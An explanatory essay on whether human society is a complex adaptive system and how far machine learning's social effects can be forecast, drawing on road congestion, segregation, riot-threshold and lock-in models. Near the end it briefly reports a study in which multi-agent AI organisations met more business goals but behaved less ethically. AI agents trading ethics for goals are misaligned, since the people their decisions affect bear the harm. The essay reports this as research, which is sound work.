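# Human society as a complex adaptive system and the limits of predicting machine learning's social effects

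## What a complex adaptive system is, and the argument built on it

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Ecosystems, immune systems and financial markets are standard examples, and many researchers add human society. Some of them argue that nobody can therefore predict with much confidence what a powerful new technology will do to society, and that the people deciding whether to release it should take this into account. For machine learning, the dispute is over whether harms that are possible, but that nobody can yet demonstrate, should count in the decision to deploy.

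Road building shows on a small scale how adaptation can defeat a plan. When a city widens a congested motorway, driving gets quicker for a while. Then residents start making trips they used to skip, firms send out more lorries, people move in from elsewhere, and the new lanes fill. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured this across 228 American metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. A ten per cent increase in the lane length of interstate highways went with a ten per cent increase in driving on them. Governments may build roads where traffic is already growing, so Duranton and Turner also predicted each city's stock of highway from old maps (routes of exploration from 1835 to 1850, railway lines of 1898, and an early plan of the interstate network) and still found that roads cause traffic. Very little of the extra driving had moved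 from other roads.

Goodwin (2026) comes to much the same conclusion in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the British transport department that gives his own views. He adds that the new travellers benefit from their trips, while other people bear the extra delay and pollution. A planner who ignores how travellers respond overestimates both how bad the roads will get without the scheme and how good they will be with it.

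Whether congestion fully returns is less settled. *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory* (2024) objects that Duranton and Turner measured traffic against road length, where urban economists normally measure delay. In each of its theoretical models, extra capacity reduces congestion even in the long run, although new drivers use up some of the gain. Drivers' adaptation upsets plans that leave it out, but this particular adaptation is regular enough to forecast. The economist Anthony Downs described the effect in 1962, and Duranton and Turner later estimated its size.

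### The working vocabulary

A *system* is a set of things that affect one another's behaviour, such as a road network and the people who drive on it. An *agent* is a part of the system that acts on the signals it receives, such as a driver who hears of a jam and turns off early. *Adaptation* is a change in the agent's rules of action as well as its actions. For example, after a month of jams, the driver might start leaving home at six instead of only reacting to each jam.

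*Emergence* is the appearance of a pattern in the whole that one cannot easily infer from the individual parts. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, uses herd immunity as an example. Once enough people are immune, an infection can't spread easily, so even people without immunity are safer, yet no single person could have herd immunity. Rizi wants to stop the word from being used vaguely, and he treats emergence as physical and measurable.

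*Nonlinearity* means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. Fifty extra cars make no difference to a motorway at midnight but can bring it to a halt at rush hour. Very different inputs may also lead to nearly the same outcome, as *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) points out.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that strengthens or weakens whatever started it. Melting Arctic ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. This is called a "positive" loop because it strengthens the original change, whether or not the result is good. A negative loop counteracts the original change. *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people became less careful as case counts fell and more careful as they rose. For parts of the pandemic,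 this kept the rate of spread near the level at which each case leads to one more, and many policies achieved surprisingly little.

### Clocks, dice and markets

A mechanical clock is *complicated*. It may have hundreds of parts, but each does the same thing every time, so someone who understands the parts can work out what the whole will do. A die is *random* because nobody can predict the next throw, although the odds are known. A market is *complex*. It has regularities, such as the tendency of turbulent days in share prices to cluster, but traders keep watching prices and one another and changing what they do. Xu and colleagues repeat a saying among economists that many theories can explain a crisis but none can predict one.

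Researchers disagree somewhat about how these kinds of system relate. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) treats the difference between complicated and complex adaptive systems as one of kind, not degree. Xu and colleagues, who call the clock "simple", place complex systems somewhere between the clock and the dice, and they treat predictability as a quantity with an upper limit that researchers can estimate. The second view is more useful here because it allows one society to be fairly clock-like in some respects (how many people will turn sixty next year) and close to dice in others. The question is then which outcomes researchers can forecast, and how far ahead.

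Not all complex systems are adaptive. Newman (2011), in *Complex Systems*, lists condensed matter alongside stock markets and "the whole of human society", but the atoms in a piece of metal do not learn. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) uses planets to illustrate the distinction. Planets can move in complex ways, with tiny changes of position leading to large changes of orbit, but they do not learn from experience or adjust to their surroundings. People do both, and no one person controls the markets and norms that result.

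### Simon, Holland and the missing definition

Many later writers start from a description by Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations and decision making. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he declined to define complex systems formally. Roughly, he meant systems with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will still have trouble inferring the properties of the whole. Simon saw this difficulty as practical, since those properties may follow from the parts in principle but are very hard to work out.

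Simon also thought that complex systems usually have a structure that makes them easier to analyse. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches of a thousand parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and whenever the telephone rings the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption loses him only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that complex systems that evolve will tend to consist of units within units, as societies consist of families, villages, firms and states, and that an analyst can often study such units separately. This is a reason for some optimism about prediction, and it comes from one of the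 field's founding papers.

John Holland, the computer scientist behind genetic algorithms (programs that breed solutions to a problem), supplied the account of adaptation. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) describes large numbers of agents that act at the same time, each following rules of the form "if this signal arrives, do that." Rules combine into blocks that the agent can reuse in new situations. The rules also change over time, usually in ways that improve the agent's performance. To improve its rules, the agent has to solve two problems.

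An adaptive agent faces two problems. The first is assigning credit, or working out which actions led to success. A chess player learns at the end of the game that she has won, but not which earlier move made the win possible, and a firm or a cell is in the same position. The second is discovering new rules. When a rule fails, a random replacement will almost certainly be worse, so the agent needs a plausible one. Holland proposes that it recombines parts of rules that have already worked. In his computer models, a rule grows stronger when it contributes to success, and new rules made by combining parts of strong ones replace the weak ones.

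A population of such agents rarely settles down, because each agent's improvement changes the conditions for the others. Holland's introductory essay, *Complex Adaptive Systems*, describes continued adaptation to an environment of "perpetual novelty". The mathematics of equilibrium is therefore of limited help, and Holland thinks the same is true of standard statistical methods such as regression. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), a survey of his legacy, adds that adaptive systems build internal models of their environment to make predictions. In society, this means that the agents a forecaster studies are also making predictions.

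Xu and colleagues say that there is no standard definition of a complex adaptive system. Their list of core traits is self-organisation, emergence, nonlinearity, adaptability and openness to the outside. It only partly overlaps with the list in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, which includes feedback and path dependence, the lasting influence of early and often accidental events. Holland did not see the lack of a definition as a problem. He observed that biology gets on well without a sharp definition of "life" or "species", and said that the field needs rigorous models. That is reasonable for research, but when someone uses the label as a premise, it matters a good deal which definition they mean.

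### Machine learning and its social effects

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict, classify or produce something, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as junk. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a model that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to come next, and has then been trained further to make its answers useful.

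A *social effect* is a change in how people live, work, decide or relate to one another. Some social effects are direct, as when a writing assistant helps a person finish a letter sooner. Others arise because people change their behaviour in response. Steinhardt imagines assistants that make it easier to write well in one style than in others, so that style comes to dominate. Text in that style may then enter the training data of later models and entrench it. Testing the assistant on single letters would not reveal this effect. An essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, describes similar feedback loops in policing, finance and culture, where people and algorithms react to each other and the algorithms change without an engineer changing them.

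Society is therefore both where a model has its effects and the source of what it learned. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) makes this point and criticizes developers because they tend to abstract away the social setting when it is so complex. Several writers, including Steinhardt, also call neural networks themselves complex adaptive systems, which is a separate claim. As long as the people using the models remained hard to understand, the argument about social effects would hold even if every model were fully transparent.

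### Risk and deep uncertainty

An outcome can be hard to forecast in two different ways. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the odds can be measured, from *uncertainty*, where there is no sound basis for odds. A life insurer faces risk because it cannot say which customers will die this year but knows fairly well how many will, and can set premiums accordingly. *Deep uncertainty* is a more recent term for cases in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model of the situation.

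Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, see deep uncertainty throughout AI governance and look to public health and climate policy for lessons. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and treats uncertainty as a structural feature of complex systems rather than a temporary gap in knowledge. This looks too strong as a general rule. People once had to guess how traffic would respond to new roads, and measurement has since removed much of that uncertainty. Measurement can presumably reduce some of the uncertainty about machine learning, but not all of it. How much it can reduce matters, because waiting for more knowledge is worthwhile only if that knowledge will become available.

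### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human society is a complex adaptive system.
2. Complex adaptive systems respond to large changes in ways that are hard to forecast.
3. The spread of machine learning is a large change to human society.
4. So the social effects of machine learning are hard to forecast.
5. This difficulty bears on whether to weigh the possible harms of machine learning when deciding to deploy it.

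American Scientist's *Uncertain Times*, which appeared during the pandemic, nearly merges steps 1 and 2 by describing society as a system of many interacting agents whose collective behaviour is usually hard to predict. Merging them is risky. One reader of Steinhardt's post complained that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they have trouble understanding it. The complaint has force against Simon's definition, which includes the difficulty of inference. Under that definition, step 2 is nearly true by definition and step 1 is the claim that needs defending, since calling society complex already concedes that it is hard to predict. Holland's definition requires only many parts that interact and adapt. Step 1 is then easy to grant, despite some objections about whether society really fits, but step 2 becomes a factual claim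 that needs evidence, and the motorway example shows that adaptive systems sometimes respond quite regularly. The argument cannot use Holland's definition for step 1 and Simon's for step 2.

Step 2 also has outright opponents, such as the blog The Roots of Progress, which rejects the idea that people cannot control complex systems, at least in the ways that matter. Its example is infectious disease. Bacteria evolve and new pandemics arise, yet clean water, a few vaccines and a small number of antibiotics have made people far safer over about 150 years. Holland likewise held that every carefully studied complex adaptive system has "lever points" where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect. Vaccines were one of his examples, though he added that there was no theory of where to look for such points. But control is different from forecasting. Much of the gain against disease came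 from trial and error, which works without much foresight as long as the early mistakes are survivable. The example is therefore stronger evidence that people can cope if step 2 is true than that step 2 is false.

Step 3 depends on what "large" means, because in a nonlinear system the size of a change is a poor guide to the size of the response. Steinhardt notes that closing one street may only shift its traffic to nearby streets without changing the city's total. For step 3 to help the argument, "large" has to mean that machine learning changes many people's abilities or incentives, and that their responses then affect one another. A large number of users would not be enough. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, applies to AI the general point that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects, but "often" leaves open which uses of AI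 will have them.

If the first three steps hold, the fourth follows, though it inherits the vagueness of "hard". The fifth does not follow, because steps 1 to 4 describe the world and what people can know about it, and such descriptions alone don't establish what anyone should do. Step 5 needs a further premise about how a rational person chooses when the consequences can't be foreseen, and people have offered opposite ones. Some hold that a serious harm deserves extra weight when nobody can estimate its odds. Others hold that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and can be left out of the decision. A developer who accepts step 4 therefore has a reason to hold back under the first premise, but can go ahead on the basis of the foreseeable effects under the second.

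## Whether human society fits the definition

The sociologist Walter Buckley called society a complex adaptive system in 1968. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, used his idea to help developers think about the setting where their models are used. They list ten traits of such systems and define one, emergence, partly by the appearance of patterns that are "hard to predict". Using the whole list to show that society is hard to predict would therefore be circular. A fairer test uses only criteria that can be checked without forecasting: whether society has many differing agents, whether they respond mainly to what is near them, whether they change their rules, and whether patterns appear that nobody chose.

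Nobody disputes that human society has many differing agents. Households, banks and ministries have different goals and knowledge, and Martin and colleagues also count a family or a company as an agent in its own right. Interactions in society are local, with some exceptions. Most people respond to their own street and workplace, much as an ant responds to the ants around it, but a finance minister also has national statistics, for which ants have no equivalent.

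### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known demonstration of a pattern that nobody chose. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) describes a simulation in which members of two groups move according to who their neighbours are.

Suppose a town is laid out like a very large chessboard, with a household on every square, blue on the dark squares and red on the light ones. Opposite edges are joined, so every household has eight neighbours, four of each colour. A household is content if at least half of its neighbours share its colour. Everyone is therefore content, and the town is thoroughly mixed.

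Now one blue household leaves for a job in another city. Its four diagonal neighbours, all blue, have three blue neighbours out of seven, or 43 per cent, so all four want to move. When one of them goes, three more blue households drop to three out of seven. The two red households that bordered both gaps have four red neighbours out of six, so they have no reason to leave, and the area turns redder.

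The departing blue households look for vacant plots where at least half the neighbours are blue, and their arrival changes the balance there too. A red household that had three red neighbours out of six now has three out of seven, so it wants to leave. The moving usually stops once everyone is content. According to Hayes (2013), families who would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80 per cent of their neighbours are of their own race.

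Zhang (2004) describes the process as a system with feedback, because one person's move gives other people a reason to move. The process also weakens the case for concluding from the finished town that its residents disliked each other, as a visitor probably would. In *Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1969) wanted to clarify how far anyone can infer people's preferences from the segregation they produce.

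Schelling's model shows that sharp separation *can* arise from mild preferences, but a historian still has to find out whether it did. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually began. Schelling himself accepted that organisations' practices cause some segregation. His households also never adapt in Holland's sense, because they react to their neighbours but keep the same rule throughout. The outcome is fairly predictable in kind, with clusters forming again and again in different places, so emergence alone doesn't make a system hard to forecast.

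### When people change their rules

Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay gives examples of people changing their behavior. A government caps pollution, and some firms install cleaner equipment while others move to countries with looser rules. A central bank cuts interest rates to help growth, and investors take bigger risks, which can lead to a bubble. New limits on campaign money lead parties to raise it through other channels. The examples are brief, and Steinhardt credits them to GPT-4, so they work better as illustrations than as evidence.

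In his COVID-19 example, people's changing caution held the reproduction number (how many people each infected person goes on to infect) close to 1. Suppose the number is at 1 and a government improves ventilation, which cuts transmission by a fifth. The number drops to 0.8 and cases fall. People then see more of their friends, and the number climbs back towards 1. An official who watched only that number would think the measure had failed, even though there are now fewer infections and people are seeing their friends more.

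Adaptation made the number hard to control here but easier to predict. A forecaster who knew about the loop would have guessed that the number would stay near 1, and would have done better than one who assumed that people would carry on as before. This case shows that something can be hard to control without being hard to predict, though writers on complex systems often treat the two as the same thing.

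In autumn 2026, artificial intelligence set off a longer chain of responses. AI agents helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) explains that the flaws had escaped notice for more than a decade because exploiting them took complex technical work. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, AI found them before any attacker did. The company had led a coalition of researchers and security firms working on the problem for two months, according to *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (ABC News, 2026). When the patches came out on 21 October, the FBI advised operators who could not install them at once to take their websites offline. The Japanese government took parts of some sites down "just to be safe".

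Attackers adapt as well. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes Google's finding that criminals use language models to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. A patch can therefore help them attack systems that have not yet installed it. This gives organisations good reason to install patches quickly, but hurried repairs can cause new faults.

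On 17 November the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, lost the internal network that its staff use for classified messages. The agency blamed trouble during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching that followed the October PHP alert. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who confirmed Clayton's account, but adds that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the maintenance. AI probably started the chain of events, since Clayton pointed to the October alert, but the connection is indirect and rests largely on what he said.

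Nobody has shown that the other outages that month belong to the same chain. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused it. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The Federal Aviation Administration also denied that AI played a part in its network fault, which led to the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years, according to *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* (Tangermann, 2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, pointed to AI on television, but he was relaying the opinion of "one guy in the tech industry".

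The NSA case still shows how a social effect can arise several steps away from a model. Everyone in the chain had a sensible reason for what they did. People testing the AI tool would have learned that it finds flaws, but not that a spy agency would tell its staff to come in late. However, anyone who has run a large computer system knows that patches sometimes break things, so an engineer in October could have foreseen this kind of trouble, though probably not where it would occur.

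### Objections to the label

The term "complex adaptive system" is useful only if it excludes some things, and some writers apply it too broadly. Steinhardt counts the Earth's climate as one, although air and water do not learn. A speaker quoted in *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI* would restrict the field to "teleonomic matter", or matter that behaves as if it had a purpose. This definition includes people and ants but excludes the weather. Holland's requirement that agents improve their rules is at least as strict, and it excludes clocks, planets and Schelling's imaginary town. Human society meets the requirement, but so do immune systems and ant colonies, so a forecaster learns little from the label alone.

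Leaving predictability out of the criteria also answers a reader's objection that Steinhardt's reasoning was circular, but step 2 then needs its own evidence. The COVID and motorway cases suggest that this evidence will vary with the outcome being predicted.

A more substantial objection is that people have foresight, laws and central institutions, which ants lack. People can spend two months preparing a repair before announcing the danger, and no ant colony could do that. Laws also make strangers predictable to one another, so a driver in Britain can assume that oncoming cars will keep to the left. Society is therefore less like an ant colony than the standard examples suggest.

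But the people who plan and make laws are part of the system too, and others respond to them. A firm's lawyers, for example, read a new rule partly to find out what it still permits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) accepts that people and institutions stand between AI and its effects, and adds that institutions adapt to new capabilities and incentives, sometimes creating new risks. Central control can also spread a failure, as when one fault in the aviation authority's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

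The reader who complained of circularity made a better point, that Steinhardt's examples mostly describe a single attempt at control, whereas people who keep trying get feedback they can use next time. Steinhardt had cited the separation of powers as a safeguard that the branches of the American government learned to get around. The reader also asked whether the government would have done worse without it, which is the right comparison and one that Steinhardt's essay doesn't make.

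People learn more from repeated attempts when the system stays the same for long enough. Researchers studying roads could compare hundreds of cities over two decades, and drivers in 2003 wanted much the same things as drivers in 1983. Security engineers can learn to test patches more carefully, but attackers are learning too, so some of the engineers' lessons will go out of date.

### Why parts of society are predictable

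Simon's 1962 paper offers a reason why much of social life is regular despite this adaptation. He called a system *nearly decomposable* when its parts interact strongly within units and only weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after some hours the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

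An observer can predict what happens in one room in the short run while ignoring the others. In the long run she must also consider the average temperatures of the other rooms, but not the details of their cubicles. Similarly, a bakery's takings next week depend on its own staff, ovens and customers. Over several years they also depend on the price of flour, but the baker can ignore the millions of decisions by farmers and shippers that went into that price.

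The approximation fails when something connects the rooms. The Finnish government's website and the NSA's internal network are almost unrelated, yet the PHP flaws led to disruption at both within a month. A widely used AI model can connect organisations in the same way, because a fault in it may reach all of them at once. The effects of a model that one hospital uses to plan its shifts should therefore be easier to foresee than those of a chatbot that most of the country consults.

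### Birhane's stronger claim

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues in *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity* that people are themselves complex adaptive systems and "inherently unpredictable". In her longer work *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), she rejects the idea that more data and computing power would make them predictable. She builds on the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who held that nobody can compress a complex system without losing some of its complexity. A model of a person that left nothing out would be as complex and unpredictable as the person. Modellers also have to decide where the system ends, and because it has no natural boundary, they can never be sure that what they left out was irrelevant.

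This shows that a perfect model of a person is impossible, but useful predictions rarely need one. Astronomers can predict where a planet will be next year while leaving out nearly everything about it. Whether a simplified model predicts well depends on whether the effects of the omitted details grow over time or average out, and Cilliers's argument doesn't settle that. Birhane says she does not oppose all prediction. Because people have habits and societies have norms, she accepts that one may be able to predict a person's "general dynamics" in a certain context and for a certain time, but she argues that *precise* predictions of particular actions are impossible.

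Even if individual people are unpredictable, their society is not necessarily unpredictable too. The life insurer can predict the total number of deaths each year fairly well without knowing which policyholders will die. In Schelling's town, by contrast, every household follows a rule that fits in one sentence, yet the result surprises most people. Birhane's claim could therefore be true without supporting the argument about machine learning's social effects.

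She also worries about the patterns that do hold. A pattern can be stable because of past injustice, and an organisation that acts on predictions based on it may help keep it stable. Amazon, for example, trained a hiring tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women.

### AI agents as participants

So far, most of the agents have been people or their organisations. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes "hybrid" societies in which AI systems also take part, learning from people's behaviour and changing it. Even very simple machines can affect how people behave. In one experiment it reviews, a small fraction of bots acting at random helped groups of people coordinate. Mathematical models suggest that a few agents who always cooperate can sustain cooperation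 in a whole population, though this depends on how the others adapt. Many of these models assume that the artificial agents are independent of one another, which may be wrong when one company owns thousands of them.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, ask when a population of AI agents would count as a society. They require agents with individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and lasting, large-scale interaction, and conclude that no existing population qualifies. Chatbots that serve billions of people do not qualify because they have no lasting influence on one another. Still, Lee and colleagues point to an experiment in which language-model agents without individual biases developed shared conventions and strong collective biases. As in Schelling's town, the pattern could not be seen in any single agent. The experiment was narrow, with two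 competing conventions and nearly identical agents.

Großmann concludes from such results that making each AI system behave well does not guarantee that a group of them will. He cites a comparison of single agents with multi-agent organisations, all built from models trained to follow the written principles of the AI company Anthropic. The organisations achieved more of their business goals but did worse on ethics. In another study, changing only the order in which the agents interacted substantially changed the group's decisions. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

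Society met the criteria before AI agents arrived, so step 1 doesn't depend on them. But they may weaken some of the separation that Simon described. Großmann observes that many institutions rely on friction. People could always have submitted hundreds of comments or legal filings, but few had the time. AI agents can do this quickly, so an office that used to hear from a few determined people may hear from many more. AI agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can put a thousand copies of the same agent through the same situation.

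Step 1 holds in a modest form. Human society consists of many agents who change their rules in response to one another, which produces some patterns that nobody chose. It also has planners, laws and fairly separate parts, which keep much of it regular. A developer therefore cannot work out a model's social effects by testing the model alone. She also has to ask who will respond to it and how far their responses will spread.

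## Why imitation and chance limit prediction of social outcomes

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where people look at what others have done before they decide. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before she does. In this model, even a tiny error in a forecaster's knowledge of who is involved and what their thresholds are could ruin her forecast.

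In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of rioters it takes for them to join in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

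The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let C(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined at one moment, C(r) will have joined at the next, and the riot stops growing when C(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is below about 12.2, the riot never gets beyond about six people. When the standard deviation passes that value, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100. No realistic survey of the crowd would detect the difference between a standard deviation of 12.1 and one of 12.3.

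Knowing the whole population doesn't solve the problem either, because a particular crowd is only a sample of it. Suppose exactly one per cent of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and random crowds of 100 gather. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 per cent have one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, whereas everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Friendships make prediction harder still, because in simulations where people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, even the crowd that matched the city most often ended with a single rioter.

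These results assume that people stick rigidly to their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made people slightly impulsive. In their version, someone with a threshold of 30 has about a 27 per cent chance of taking part when 25 others are rioting, and about a 2 per cent chance when 10 are. People can also drop out after joining. This extra randomness often made riots easier to predict. With rigid thresholds and the critical spread of 12.2, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the simulated crowds, and in the rest the riot fizzled out. With impulsive people, the crowds converged on full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached and filled the gap that would otherwise have stopped the riot from spreading.

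Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, while crowds of ten stayed hard to predict. Impulsiveness also made some crowds harder to predict. A crowd with far too few instigators will certainly stay quiet if everyone is rigid, but if people are impulsive, a chance act may set it off. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this could help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Neither paper measured the thresholds of real people, so the models show how imitation can make a group unpredictable, but not how often it does.

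### When early luck locks in

In Granovetter's basic model, the outcome depends on who is in the crowd. In other cases it also depends on who happens to act first, which is called *path dependence*. The economist Brian Arthur described how it arises when people choose between technologies.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first they drive on both. Once one side gets clearly ahead, it is safer to join it, and soon everyone does. Which side wins might depend on a dog running into the road on the first morning. Arthur calls this *increasing returns*, meaning that the more people choose an option, the more it is worth to the next person.

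Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version of Arthur's model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer gets a benefit of 10 from her favourite and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already chosen the same technology. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first each takes her favourite, so the lead shifts back and forth at random. But once one technology, say A, is more than 20 buyers ahead, its larger following is worth more than 2 points, and even buyers who naturally prefer B do better with A. From then on, everyone chooses A. Someone who knew all the benefits and the exact mix of buyers could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

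Under diminishing returns, the effect of the same kind of accident fades. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. A technology that gets ahead therefore becomes less attractive, and its rivals catch up. Arthur calls a market predictable if someone can forecast market shares in advance with an error that keeps shrinking as more people choose. In his model, this holds for markets with diminishing returns but not for those with increasing returns. Diminishing returns also help explain why induced traffic was regular enough to measure, since each extra driver makes a road slower for the next one.

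Arthur also argued that a market can lock in the worse technology. In one example, technology A is better for the first few buyers, but B would be much better if many people used it. Each buyer in turn sensibly picks A, and B never gets started. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee this, so the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert replies that buyers and sellers of a new technology often don't know which one will turn out better, and so don't know which to subsidise. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational guesses about what later buyers will choose can even strengthen the tendency to lock in.

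Railway gauge is a good real example of how chance and imitation shape outcomes. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, largely because the engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but new lines adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to.

The QWERTY keyboard is a more disputed example. The economic historian Paul David attributed its success to the accident that early typing schools taught touch typing on it. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to studies in which the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most two to six per cent more efficient, which would make the lock-in fairly harmless. However, a keyboard can win by accident without being much worse than its rivals, and the accident is what matters for forecasting. All such cases are hard to settle because nobody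 can rerun the nineteenth century, for instance with Stephenson in a different job, to see which gauge wins.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website to rerun a small piece of history. On the site, later known as Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

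The website assigned people at random. About a fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, all starting with zero downloads, and about 700 visitors of the same kind. If a song's success depended only on how good it was, it should have done about equally well in all eight worlds.

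The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first run, with 7,149 people, showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second, with 7,192 people, showed visitors to the eight worlds a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

They measured a song's success by its *market share*, its fraction of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the differences between a song's shares across all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged the results over all 48 songs. A song with 5 per cent of the downloads in one world and 2 per cent in another would contribute a difference of 3 percentage points for that pair. Two groups of 700 people will differ somewhat by chance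 even if nobody imitates anybody, so for comparison they split the people who had seen no counts into two random halves, measured the difference between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

In both runs, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Success was also less predictable when people could see the counts, and both effects were larger in the second run. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. Better songs did better on average. The best ones never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

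This is strong evidence that imitation causes unpredictability, because the random assignment rules out most other explanations. The comparison between the two runs is weaker evidence. Women made up 36 per cent of the participants in the first run and 74 per cent in the second, because the researchers recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers. The sorted list probably also helped popular songs by putting them where people look first, so some of the increase may come from laziness rather than respect for other people's taste. This makes little difference for forecasting, since online shops and video sites sort their lists too.

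Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is much stronger in real markets, where people see advertisements, read reviews and talk to friends. They conclude that experts fail to pick hits partly because nothing knowable in advance determines which products will succeed. Within any single world of the experiment, the winners would have seemed obvious afterwards.

### How much a perfect forecaster could know

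A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacks data or a good model, which she could fix, or because the outcome still depended on chance when she made it. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple way to separate these two causes.

They divide the causes of success into skill and luck. Skill, written q, covers every stable property that could help, including quality, reputation and fit with the times. Luck, written ε, is whatever is left. Success is then s = f(q) + ε, where f(q) is the average success of things with skill q. Even a forecaster who knows q perfectly can do no better than to predict that average. Her errors will be the differences between things that have the same skill and different luck. Let F be the variance that remains among things of equal skill, as a fraction of the total variance:

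F = (average variance of success at a given level of skill) ÷ (total variance of success)

*Explained variance*, or R², is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's total squared error to the total squared differences from the mean. For the perfect forecaster, that ratio is F, so the highest R² anyone can reach is 1 − F.

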